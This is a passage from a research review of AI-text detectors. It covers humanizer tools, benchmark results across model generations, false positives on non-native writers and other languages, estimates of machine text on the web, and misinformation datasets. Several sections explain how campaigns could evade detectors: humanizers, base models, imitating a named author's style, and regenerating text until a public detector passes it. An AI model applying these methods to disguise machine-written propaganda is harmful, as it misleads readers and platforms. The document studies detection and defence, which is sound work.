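| Pangram's test model, no humanized training text | 100% | 95.7% |
| DAMAGE | 100% | 98.3% |

DAMAGE's result implies a total variation distance of at least 0.93 between the human essays and the humanized ones. The humanizers therefore left plenty of evidence in the text that Binoculars failed to use. Pangram's model already did well without training on humanized examples, so adding them raised its detection rate by less than three percentage points at this false-positive rate.

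At the default thresholds, the training seems to have helped much more, raising detection of humanized text from 73.1% to 97.5%. But the false-positive rate also rose, from 0.27% to 3.4%, so most of the apparent gain came from flagging more texts of every kind. Training on all 19 tools raised the false-positive rate to 6%. The worst tools introduce clumsy grammar and typing errors, and a detector that learns to associate these with machines may flag text by people who make similar mistakes.

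### Why tests of humanizers disagree

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) reported far more pessimistic results in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They collected 642 abstracts of papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each: a rewrite of the human abstract with the full paper as context, a rewrite without it, and a new abstract based on the paper alone. Pangram 3.2 missed 13–19% of these versions, depending on the publication period, and GPTZero missed 38–44%. After the humanizer Undetectable AI had rewritten them, each detector missed at least 96%.

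A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust to a different humanizer, StealthGPT. Pangram missed at most 5% of the humanized texts in any genre. OriginalityAI missed between 2% and 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%.

The definition of machine text can't explain the gap, even though two of Gemini's three versions started from a human abstract and the detectors were arguably right to accept them. Each version made up a third of the total, so even if every text that a detector caught had been a newly written abstract, the detector would still have missed at least 88% of those abstracts.

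Text type alone is also an unlikely explanation. The humanized abstracts averaged 229 words, close to the length of the drafts behind StealthGPT's blog posts (about 200 words), and Pangram missed no more than 2% of those posts. Pangram also caught 97% of the newly written abstracts before the humanizer changed them, so abstracts are not especially hard to judge.

The choice of threshold may explain some of the difference. Karr and colleagues used 0.5 throughout. Jabarian and Imas calculated a separate threshold for each genre in their main test, and Pangram's threshold for reviews was below 0.01. If they kept these thresholds for humanized text, reviews were much easier to catch than at 0.5. However, Pangram also caught every humanized novel excerpt, even though its threshold for that genre was close to 1.

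The most plausible cause is the difference in tools. *DAMAGE* placed StealthGPT among the eight best writers and trained its detector on their output. It placed Undetectable AI among the seven worst, which it left out of the final model's training. If Pangram's commercial detector was trained the same way, Jabarian and Imas tested it on a tool whose output it was trained on, and Karr and colleagues tested it on one that was left out. GPTZero also did worse on Undetectable AI, which suggests that the tools themselves differ and that Pangram's training is not the only cause. Undetectable AI may also have improved since *DAMAGE*, so the date could matter too, though a newer detector alone clearly gave no protection.

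But a test from October 2026 found the opposite for the same brand. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, analysed a public leaderboard that runs 33 machine-written texts, such as essays, emails and news articles, through 11 commercial humanizers and then seven commercial detectors. On average, the detectors gave Undetectable AI's output a 13% probability of being human. If they had missed 96% of the texts at a threshold of 0.5, the average would have been at least 48%.

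The leaderboard used different texts and possibly different detectors or another version of the humanizer. The detection companies may also have retrained their products since. The results don't show which of these differences mattered. Average human probability on the leaderboard ranged from 13% to 96% across humanizers, so a test of one gives little information about the others. According to Wang and colleagues' review of earlier work, rewriting systems that use a detector's feedback evade detection better than plain paraphrasing, which sometimes makes text easier for Fast-DetectGPT to detect.

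### Human writing that a model has edited

Karr and colleagues also measured how often detectors flag text when people use a model to improve their own prose. When Gemini worked from only the human abstract, Pangram flagged 64% of the results for papers from 2013–2015 and 80% for papers from 2023–2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Moving the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 made little difference for the recent papers.

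The study calls these light edits, but the prompt asked Gemini to improve the writing and make at least some changes, not just to correct the grammar, so some of the edited texts may have kept little of the author's wording. The study doesn't settle whether flagging them is a mistake. It counts the same flags as correct when it calculates how much machine text the detectors missed, and as false positives when it estimates the risk to honest authors.

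A university might want to know about any use of AI, but most of these flags would distract a defender against misinformation. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 articles that people wrote and then polished with a model, and 100 articles that a campaign generated and humanized. At its rates for the recent abstracts, Pangram would flag about 800 of the polished articles and three of the campaign's. Rates for news articles may differ, but a detector that flags most polished text can still miss most of the text that was altered to avoid detection.

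Unedited human text was much easier to classify. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013–2015, which suggests a false-positive rate below about 1%. Pangram flagged 15% of the originals from 2023–2025, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Some of those authors had probably used AI, although the study could not check. The rates also varied greatly by field. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of recent chemistry abstracts.

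Zero-shot detectors, by contrast, usually classify edited text as human. Wang and colleagues report that Perrone and Romano found that Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 91–94% of directly generated text at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten. In Wang and colleagues' own experiment, models rewrote passages from US government agencies in a stereotypical chatbot style. On rewrites by 2026 models, the two detectors had AUROCs of 0.39 and 0.37, so they usually rated the machine version as more human than the original.

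After an open humanizer rewrote the machine versions again, these two detectors recognised them more easily, and their AUROCs across all the passages rose from about 0.55 to between 0.65 and 0.69. Jev, a general-purpose model that estimates the probability of each answer to a multiple-choice question, did much better, though humanizing lowered its AUROC from 0.94 to 0.86. At a threshold of 0.5, it also classified 24% of the human originals as machine-written.

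Karr and colleagues used a version of Pangram older than Pangram 4 and reduced both detectors' results to a single score, so their study doesn't assess GPTZero's and Pangram 4's separate labels for AI-assisted writing. Those labels would let a moderator ignore polished human text if the detector could distinguish it from machine text that a humanizer has disguised.

### Damage to quality and facts

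Humanizers often make a text worse. Masrour and colleagues found that the weakest tools produced invented citations, stray question marks and nonsensical sentences. They also had GPT-4o choose the more fluent of two passages, one original and one humanized. It chose the humanized version 26% of the time for the best group of tools, 15% for the middle group and 3% for the worst. A language model may favour the style of other language models, so these figures could exaggerate the damage a human reader would notice.

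Factual errors are harder to spot because the text can still read well. Jabarian and Imas reproduce a machine-written news story about a North Dakota bill on cultural training for legislators, which the state senate rejected by 26 votes to 20. StealthGPT's rewrite kept the vote count but attributed the defeat to "a recent court loss" and turned a dispute about state policy into one about the federal government.

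Wang and colleagues measured such changes with a program that compares each original with its rewrite. Of the 33 leaderboard texts, 20 contained numbers, names or passages in quotation marks that the program could check. Each commercial humanizer changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35–65% of the 20 texts. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11–58%. The next table combines the results for all 11 tools and compares them with those for the open humanizer, which rewrote the government texts.

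| Detail changed or missing | Commercial humanizers | Open humanizer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and dates | 12% | 3% |
| Names of people and organisations | 14% | 0.5% |
| Passages in quotation marks | 90% | 71% |

The figure for quotations in the commercial test should be read with some caution, because only 6 of the 15 quoted passages were statements by named people. The rest were things like sample phrases, which a writer can reword without making the text false. In the government texts, 13 of 18 quoted passages were attributed statements, so the open humanizer's changes were more often real misquotations.

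When a second AI system audited the changes the program had flagged, about one in six turned out not to be real changes. The program can also miss a false statement if the right number appears elsewhere in the text. For instance, it accepted a rewrite that changed advice to rest two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before.

Tools that evaded detectors better did not reliably change more facts. Across the eleven commercial tools, the correlation between preserving details and evading detectors was −0.46 (95% confidence interval −0.65 to 0.08). The sample is too small to rule out a trade-off, but some tools evaded detectors poorly and still changed many facts.

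How much these errors harm a campaign depends on what it publishes. A changed date may not matter to a spam site that invents its stories. Errors matter more to a campaign that imitates a local newspaper, because readers and fact-checkers can easily disprove a wrong name or vote count. If a humanizer damages a number or name in 30% of articles, a campaign that publishes 1,000 articles has about 300 with such errors. Software can find some of them, but an editor would have to read the articles to find changes like the imaginary court case, which is labour that machine text was supposed to save.

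Rewriting an article to evade detectors can expose a campaign that uses many sites, because the rewriting may also change quotations. If the campaign invents a statement by a minister and rewrites the article separately for 50 sites, the statement may appear in dozens of different wordings, all in quotation marks. This would give investigators a reason to compare the articles.

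## Tests of detectors against successive generations of models

The theory of the ideal test implies that language models become harder to detect as they get better at predicting human text. OpenAI's results with two detectors seemed to confirm this. In 2019 its detector for GPT-2 recognised about 95% of that model's output. On 31 January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a free online classifier trained on text from several companies' models. In OpenAI's evaluation on a set of difficult English texts, the classifier labelled 26% of the machine texts and 9% of the human texts "likely AI-written". OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July, citing its low accuracy.

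However, the two results come from very different tests. The 2019 detector only had to recognise the output of a single model, which it had been trained on, while the 2023 classifier was tested on many models and a deliberately hard set of texts. Later tests contradict the simple prediction that stronger models are harder to detect. In 2025 and 2026, the best detectors caught nearly all the ordinary output of far stronger models, but they did worse on text that lacked the usual style of an AI assistant.

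### Four detectors and four models in 2025

In August 2025 the economists Jabarian and Imas published a comparison of detectors based on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews. Four models each wrote a counterpart to every passage, similar in length and with the same content in different words. They then tested three commercial detectors and an open one built on the language model RoBERTa and trained on GPT-2 text. The table gives the error rates at a threshold of 0.5.

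| Detector | Human texts flagged | GPT-4.1 texts missed | Claude Opus 4 texts missed | Claude Sonnet 4 texts missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The RoBERTa detector no longer worked well. Its miss rates were low only because it flagged almost everything, including 95% of the human passages. A different threshold would not have helped on news, where its AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

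The commercial detectors had kept up much better. GPTZero and OriginalityAI missed Claude Opus 4 most often, while Pangram did worst on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Jabarian and Imas propose that users decide what false-positive rate they can accept, then compare how much machine text each detector misses at that rate. With a false-positive cap of 0.5%, only Pangram stayed accurate. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, because almost all its scores were close to 0 or 1. It met the cap only at a threshold above 0.9, where it missed more machine text. OriginalityAI met the cap easily, but even at a threshold of 0.1 it missed 30% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

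OriginalityAI's misses were mainly excerpts from novels. It gave many machine-written excerpts low scores but human ones even lower scores, so a very low threshold for novels alone would have separated the two. On news, the genre closest to many misinformation campaigns, each of the three commercial detectors missed at most 1.7% of any model's articles and flagged at most 1% of the human ones, with thresholds chosen for that genre. These rates are somewhat optimistic because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages on which they measured the errors.

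Pangram produced no false positives on 1,992 human passages at a threshold of 0.5, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 false flags per million human texts. The passages came from public collections of news, reviews and old novels. A company that trains its detector on public text may have used some of them, and its detector could then do better on those passages than on new writing.

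### Frontier models as detectors in 2026

Desai and colleagues ran a much larger test in November 2026, using 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets of news, fiction, essays, peer reviews and other writing, including the collection of Jabarian and Imas. Models wrote 16,149 of these documents entirely, and people wrote 11,689. In nearly all the others, a model wrote up or polished a person's ideas.

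Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97.3% of the fully machine-written texts, and Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7%. Of the 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram flagged none. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught almost 99% of the fully machine-written texts, but each flagged about ten of the English human-written texts.

These results imply a total variation distance of at least about 0.96 between the human and machine texts in the datasets. Accidental differences, such as formatting, may account for part of this distance. But at the documents' average length of 751 words, ordinary machine text has not become nearly indistinguishable from human text, as theorists worried it would.

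One of the paper's authors is from Pangram and another is from Google DeepMind, and both companies supported the research. These companies also made the two detectors with the fewest false positives. The datasets are public, so others can repeat the test. Desai and colleagues cite a September 2026 evaluation by the company Vals AI, which used private writing samples. It also found that two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, could compete with commercial detectors.

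To measure progress, the team gave the same 860 documents to 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. GPT-4o, from 2024, judged who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2, from 2025, and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 83%.

Accuracy correlated strongly (0.94) with general capability across the 61 models that had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. A verdict counted as correct only if the model judged both the prose and the ideas correctly, so accuracy here measures more than the detection of machine text. General capability may not be the cause of the higher accuracy, because newer models have probably also seen more machine-written text in training, which could help them recognise it.

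A model's training data may include the documents in public datasets. Desai and colleagues therefore tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended. Both models judged the prose almost as accurately as they had judged older fiction.

A test on recent news gave less reassuring results. The team collected 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026, when all the tested models were already public. Pangram 4.1 labelled 188 of them as AI. Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95% of those 188, but Gemini 4 Carbon flagged only 78%, so it disagreed with Pangram about some 41 articles. Nobody knows who wrote those articles. Either Gemini missed many machine-written articles or Pangram wrongly flagged some human ones, even though both detectors had looked nearly perfect on the benchmarks. Newsrooms also produce mixed text,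 where the right label may depend on how much editing counts as machine writing.

### Why stronger models have not escaped detection

The link between perplexity and detection doesn't hold for models further trained as assistants. That training can give them writing habits that most humans don't share.

Commercial detectors seem to depend heavily on these habits. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, continue from the first sentences of 256 human passages. On average, GPTZero gave the base model's continuations a 96.7% probability of being human, and Pangram gave them 98.8%. For the instruction-tuned version, the averages were 30.3% and 17.1%.

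Pangram gave the base model's continuations an average probability of 98.8% of being human-written, so it can have detected very few of them. At most 2.4% can have received a probability of 50% or less.

Llama-3-8B dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the models in the 2026 tests. If detection depended mainly on how well a model predicts text, its output should have been easier to detect than theirs. The most likely explanation is that the detectors respond to features produced by assistant training more than to anything common to all machine text. The detectors' training would encourage this, because many of the machine-written examples they are trained on come from assistants.

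The theorems limit what a detector can do when human and machine text have similar distributions. Assistant training has kept those distributions different, so the experiments largely do not conflict with the theory.

Despite the base model's success, its text may still be detectable. A detector can prove that two distributions differ, but not that they are alike, and one trained on base-model text might do much better. The test by Radvand and colleagues compares a text with the suspected model's own probabilities, so it doesn't need the text to have an assistant's style. A direct check of the theory would compare several generations of base models, using a detector trained on each. This would be difficult for outsiders because large AI companies seldom release the base versions of their best models.

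Models from the same company also seem to share a writing style that carries over from one release to the next. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the company behind each text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. It could even identify the company behind texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which were released after it. But it never named the exact version of any of the 24 models released in 2026.

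Claude Opus 5.5's stated reasons give some idea of this style in news. By its account, GPT models point out gaps in the evidence and avoid inventing details, Claude models tend to end on a quotation, and Gemini models use dramatic adjectives and give invented people common names.

Such verdicts could mislead an investigator who wants to know where a campaign gets its text. Opus named the right company only 20% of the time for texts from eight other companies' models. Opus and two other models attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both open-weight models from Chinese companies. Desai and colleagues suggest that the developers trained these models on Claude's output, as Anthropic has alleged. If a campaign ran Kimi K3 on its own computers, an investigator who relied on style would suspect Anthropic, which would have no record of the campaign's requests.

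### Imitating a particular author

A campaign can avoid the usual assistant style without using a base model, by asking an assistant to write like someone else. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of this method against three commercial detectors.

The test used 495 passages by 99 well-known writers of blogs, fiction and scientific papers, all from before 2022 and about 500 words long. For each writer, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read the five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style on a subject the model chose. For comparison, each model also wrote a piece on the same topic from a plain prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". There were 297 pieces of each kind. The table gives the share that each detector missed at its default setting.

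| Detector | Plain prompt | Imitated blogs | Imitated fiction | Imitated scientific writing | All imitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 4% | 1% | 25% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 6% | 2% | 24% | 11% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.3% | 19% | 5% | 29% | 18% |

Five samples and a short instruction raised the miss rate from under 1% to between 10% and 18%. Every detector did worst on scientific writing, perhaps because, like the factual text that Radvand and colleagues tested, it leaves little choice of words.

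Detection rates also varied by model. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific pieces by Gemini 3.1 Pro but only four of the 33 by Claude Opus 4.8. For OriginalityAI, GPT-5.5 was the hardest model to detect in that genre. With so few pieces in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but there is again no sign that one model is the hardest for every detector.

Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict as a miss because a model had written each piece from start to finish. A moderator who also acted on "Mixed" verdicts would have missed a smaller share of the imitations, 6% with Pangram and 9% with GPTZero.

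The test didn't include news, so its rates may not apply to a campaign that imitates a local newspaper. It also gave each model only one attempt and no access to the detectors. A campaign could write several versions of an article, run them through a public detector and publish one that passes. If each version had an independent 10% chance of passing, the campaign would need ten versions on average, which a model can write for little money.

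A model can imitate some real people without being given samples of their writing. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forum where each was active, and asked for two comments in each user's style. They then asked Opus to guess who had written the comments. It named the intended user from at least one comment for 74 of the 166 accounts that it both rated as familiar and could recognise from their real comments. It never did so for accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor recognised. The result suggests that a campaign could impersonate prolific users without first collecting their posts, but the experiment didn't measure whether the comments would fool human readers or pass a detector.

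### False positives among different writers

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that detectors had an average false-positive rate of 61.3% on essays by non-native English writers, which is still the best-known evidence that detectors treat people unfairly. Schnell adds that 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector, and 18 by all seven. When Liang's team had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%. Richer vocabulary raises perplexity, and the detectors relied partly on high perplexity as a sign of human writing.

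More recent tests of trained commercial detectors have had much better results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* tested GPTZero on the essays in nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Three of the six application rounds took place before ChatGPT could have had much influence, and GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from those rounds. It was no more likely to flag essays by international applicants, or by people who had to take an English test, than essays by other applicants.

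GPTZero's makers gave this study free access to the detector. But the essays were private, so the detector is unlikely to have been trained on them, which makes this stronger evidence than a test on public text. The main limitation is that the writers were applicants to a competitive programme taught in English. They probably write English better than the average learner, and many may have revised their essays carefully.

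Desai and colleagues' test documents include 657 essays by English learners. Unless the team excluded some of these from its count of false positives, Pangram flagged none of them and Gemini 4 Carbon at most one. That would put Pangram's underlying false-positive rate for such essays below about 0.5%. The very high rates of 2023 therefore seem to have come from the methods of the time rather than an unavoidable overlap between learners' English and machine text.

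Detectors still differ widely in how often they flag human writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, whereas OriginalityAI flagged 19, including 10% of the fiction. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a smaller test on ten articles that the Guild, an American writers' organisation, published between 2020 and 2022. Pangram and Grammarly classified all ten as human, while Sidekicker rated all ten as mostly AI-generated. Ten articles are too few to estimate a low error rate, but enough to identify a detector that flags everything.

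Detectors remain weak in languages other than English. Desai and colleagues left 2,002 human documents out of their false-positive rates, mainly because they weren't in English. They suspected that some of them involved machine translation, and some English web pages had similar problems. The published accuracies for all human documents imply that Pangram flagged between 0.3% and 0.9% of the excluded ones, Gemini 4 Carbon about 1.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 about 3.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol about 5%. Some of these flags may have been correct, but if most were errors, GPT-6.1 Sol was around 50 times as likely to flag a human text in this group as in the English one.

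Detectors trained mainly on English can do far worse on other languages, as Ozaman's test of two public detectors on Kazakh showed. A platform that fights campaigns in many languages would therefore have to measure the false-positive rate separately for each language.

Nearly all these tests take their human samples from before ChatGPT, because that is the surest way to know that a person wrote them, so they can't measure how often detectors wrongly flag what people write today. People who read a lot of machine text may pick up its phrases, and the Authors Guild reports that some authors have changed their style to avoid sounding like AI. If many people do either, the distribution of human writing shifts, and a threshold set on old texts may no longer give the intended false positive rate.

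Disputes over new texts are also hard to settle. In May 2026, a short story in the magazine *Granta* drew accusations of AI use after Pangram flagged it. According to Desai and colleagues, the author was later cleared of misconduct and won the overall Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The low error rates on old texts made a false flag unlikely, but they weren't proof of who wrote this story.

### Whether detectors can keep pace

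A University of Kentucky guide for teachers warns that a detector's effectiveness changes as companies release new models. Results since 2019 support this for detectors that nobody updates. The RoBERTa detector, trained on GPT-2, was useless against the models of 2025. Tufts and colleagues found that seven research detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, performed poorly on models and kinds of text that were new to them.

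Companies can retrain their detectors, which has worked well against ordinary machine text and can also help against deliberate evasion. Masrour and colleagues trained a model to get past their own detector, and the detector still caught the model's output.

A good detector may not need retraining for every release. Epoch AI tested a version of GPTZero dated 11 May 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and it caught 97 of the 99 pieces that Opus 4.8 wrote from plain prompts. This fits the finding that a company's successive models share a style. However, the advantage lasts only as long as that style does. The style persists because of how developers train assistants, and a company that wanted its model to write more like a person could change that training.

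More capable models are also better at judging whether a text is machine-written, as the steep rise in accuracy since 2024 shows. A platform can switch to a new model as soon as it comes out, without collecting training examples, but a campaign can use the same model to write its texts. Most of the machine texts in the large test by Desai and colleagues came from datasets whose makers hadn't tried to hide the source. The correlation between capability and accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a platform would do against a campaign that also uses the newest model and tries to hide the source.

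The writer has an advantage before publication, because a campaign can check its text against detectors that anyone can buy and revise it until it passes. It can also use a commercial humanizer, although these tools have given very uneven results. The defender gains an advantage later, because published text stays the same while detectors improve. A platform that stores old posts can rescan them with newer detectors and may uncover a campaign it first missed. That can help identify the people behind the campaign, but too late for readers who have already believed the posts.

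With an open-weight model, a campaign can start from a base model or train away the assistant style. The results for Llama-3-8B are strong evidence that this can defeat current detectors, at least until their makers add such text to the training data. But a base model is harder to control, so someone has to steer it towards the intended message and discard the failures. A campaign that needs thousands of articles on a set theme may prefer an ordinary assistant and accept a higher risk of detection.

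Imitation is the easier route because the assistant keeps following instructions. Epoch AI's results suggest that a single attempt usually fails, but that enough imitations pass to supply a campaign that can check them against a detector before publishing. A platform may be able to tolerate missing one text in ten if a source publishes many. If each article had an independent 90% chance of detection, the detector would flag about 18 of a site's 20 articles. It would flag almost none from a campaign that published only the versions that had passed.

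Jabarian and Imas expect their own results to go out of date and recommend regular public audits of detectors, like the stress tests regulators run on banks. Such audits would have to include imitated and altered text, and several languages. If Epoch AI had tested only plain prompts, it would have found that all three detectors caught at least 99% of machine text.

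## Field studies of machine text online and in misinformation campaigns

Web pages lack the labels that identify machine-written text in detector tests, but a large sample can still show how much text on the open web comes from language models. By August 2026 about a quarter of web pages contained machine-written text. Machine text is now so common that even a perfect detector would mostly flag ordinary pages. Such a detector would also miss the human-written text that several documented campaigns relied on heavily. Investigators identified those campaigns from other evidence, such as AI companies' records of their users' requests.

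### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of regular scans of the public web, using 71 scans made between January 2019 and August 2026. From each scan they drew up to 20,000 websites and then a random selection of pages from each site. Because a simple random sample would contain very few pages from the most prominent sites, they sorted sites into six tiers by how many important sites link to them, and took every site in the top tier. They weighted the results to represent all pages in the archive with at least 500 characters of text.

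The team ran an open version of Pangram's detector on every page and corrected the results for the detector's errors. It estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with machine-written or machine-edited text |
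|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most-linked tier of sites | 11.6% |
| Least-linked tier of sites | 27.5% |

The two least-linked tiers, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, accounted for about four-fifths of the growth. Differences in language, page length and links explain only part of the gap between .com and .gov. When the team adjusted the estimates to assume the same mix of pages for every type of site, they were 26.4% for .com and 7.5% for .gov, although the .gov figure depends on predictions for kinds of page that .gov sites rarely contain.

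These figures describe all the pages that exist at a given time, including old ones. The share is higher among new pages, and Visokay and colleagues cite a study by Dolezal and colleagues in which about 35% of newly archived English pages were machine-written or machine-assisted by mid-2025. Newspapers contain less machine text. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers, and it labelled 9.1% of the articles as AI-generated or mixed. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind logins and misses much of social media, so the web estimate doesn't apply to posts and comments.

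### Estimating a share from unreliable verdicts

A detector can be wrong about many individual pages and still give a good estimate of the overall share. Suppose it flags a share *t* of machine pages and a share *a* of human pages. If the true machine share is *π*, the share it flags is

*f* = *tπ* + *a*(1 − *π*), so *π* = ( *f* − *a* ) / ( *t* − *a* ).

In a hypothetical sample of 100,000 pages, 25,000 are machine-written, and the detector has a true-positive rate of 72% and a false-positive rate of 8%. It correctly flags 18,000 machine pages and wrongly flags 6,000 human ones, so it flags 24% of all pages, and a quarter of those flags are wrong. It also misses 7,000 machine pages. Even so, the formula gives the correct machine-written share, (0.24 − 0.08)/(0.72 − 0.08) = 25%. If the pages are independent, random variation would normally move this estimate by less than half a percentage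 point. The estimate requires knowing how often the detector makes each kind of error, but not which pages it got wrong.

Mistakes about those rates bias the estimate, however large the sample. The estimate would be 27.3% if the researcher believed the false-positive rate was 6%, and 22.6% if they believed it was 10%. Most of the work in such a study therefore goes into measuring the detector's errors.

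Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on the 30 scans from before 2022, when the web contained very little machine text. They had set the open detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts in benchmark collections, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. To check that these were errors and not early machine text, they ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open detector had flagged. The benchmark rate of 1% therefore understated the open detector's false-positive rate on web pages.

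The team couldn't estimate a true-positive rate from old pages, so it used labelled collections, leaving out the one Pangram had used to train the open detector. Including that collection would have raised the apparent true-positive rate on fully machine-written English text from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimated share of machine text by roughly a fifth.

The team also ran Binoculars on pages containing English, because two detectors that make unrelated errors provide more information than one. The errors on human pages were almost unrelated, with both detectors flagging 5,278 of the old pages, compared with 5,422 expected by chance. But in the fitted model, Binoculars' true-positive rate on web pages was barely different from its false-positive rate, so the English estimate depends mainly on the open Pangram detector.

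The open detector is weak outside English. It caught 36.3% of the machine texts in the one multilingual collection the team used. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, caught 70.8% of the same texts, so they contained evidence that the open detector missed. Pangram charges by the word, which made it too expensive to run on five million pages.

The formula can compensate for a low true-positive rate, but it also magnifies any error in that rate. If false positives are negligible, an estimate of 17% for pages without English implies that the detector flagged about 6% of them. If the true-positive rate on these pages were actually 50%, the estimated share would be 12%, and if the rate were 25%, the share would be 25%. Both shares are well outside the published 95% interval of 15.4–18.4%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the multilingual collection contains output from 2023 models, and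 more than half of the non-English pages are in languages missing from the team's validation texts. English pages would have the higher share in either case, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Detectors on misinformation datasets

In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) applied detectors to four collections that probably contain misinformation or propaganda. They trained two multilingual classifiers on different labelled texts. They counted a text as machine-written only if one classifier was completely confident that it was and the other did not completely rule it out.

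| Collection | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Social media posts matched to fact-checked claims, 2023 | 1.85% |
| English articles on US elections, 2023: real | 2.61% |
| English articles on US elections, 2023: fake | 3.27% |
| Facebook posts on the war in Gaza, October 2023 to January 2024 | 3.16% |
| Posts on X about the 2024 US election | 0.9% |

The same rule flagged between 0.25% and 5.8% of human-written texts in labelled collections. Every figure in the table is within that range, so no figure alone proves that a collection contains machine text.

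The change over time is better evidence. The rule flagged 0.93% of the fact-checked posts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and 1.85% of those from 2023, with about 25,000 posts in each year. On labelled collections, at least 93% of the rule's flags were correct, so Macko and colleagues conclude that at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts were machine-written or machine-edited. But at least half of the texts in the labelled collections were machine-written, and a flag is much less likely to be correct where machine text is rare.

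Using the 2021 flag rate of 0.93% as the false-positive rate avoids this mistake. On the labelled collection most similar to these posts, the rule caught about 50% of machine texts. The estimated share for 2023 is therefore (1.85 − 0.93)/(49.9 − 0.93), or about 1.9%. This is close to the published figure only because the false positives and the misses happen to cancel out. About half of the individual flags in 2023 would be wrong, not 7%, which matters to anyone acting on them.

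The differences between languages are harder to interpret. Among the Facebook posts on Gaza, the rule flagged over 10% of those in French, about 4.7% of those in English and under 0.5% of those in Arabic, Hebrew and Hindi. But for Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, Macko and colleagues ignored confident flags from one of the classifiers because its false-positive rate in those languages was above 10%. This makes a low figure for Arabic more likely, whatever the true share. Comparing languages would require correcting for the error rates in each.

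*Machine-Made Media* (2023) compared known misinformation sites with mainstream news sites. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), summarising this kind of work, reports that detectors run on 15 million articles showed the share of machine-written news rising by 57% on mainstream sites and 474% on misinformation and propaganda sites by mid-2023. These are relative increases, so a rise from 1% to about 5.7% would count as 474%. The figures suggest that misinformation sites adopted language models faster, but don't establish that most of their articles were machine-written. All these collections end in 2024 or earlier, so they can't show how campaigns use the models of 2025 and 2026.

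### What exposed documented campaigns

DC Weekly posed as an American news site with invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian network that planted false stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated its claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected almost everything the site had posted and studied 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

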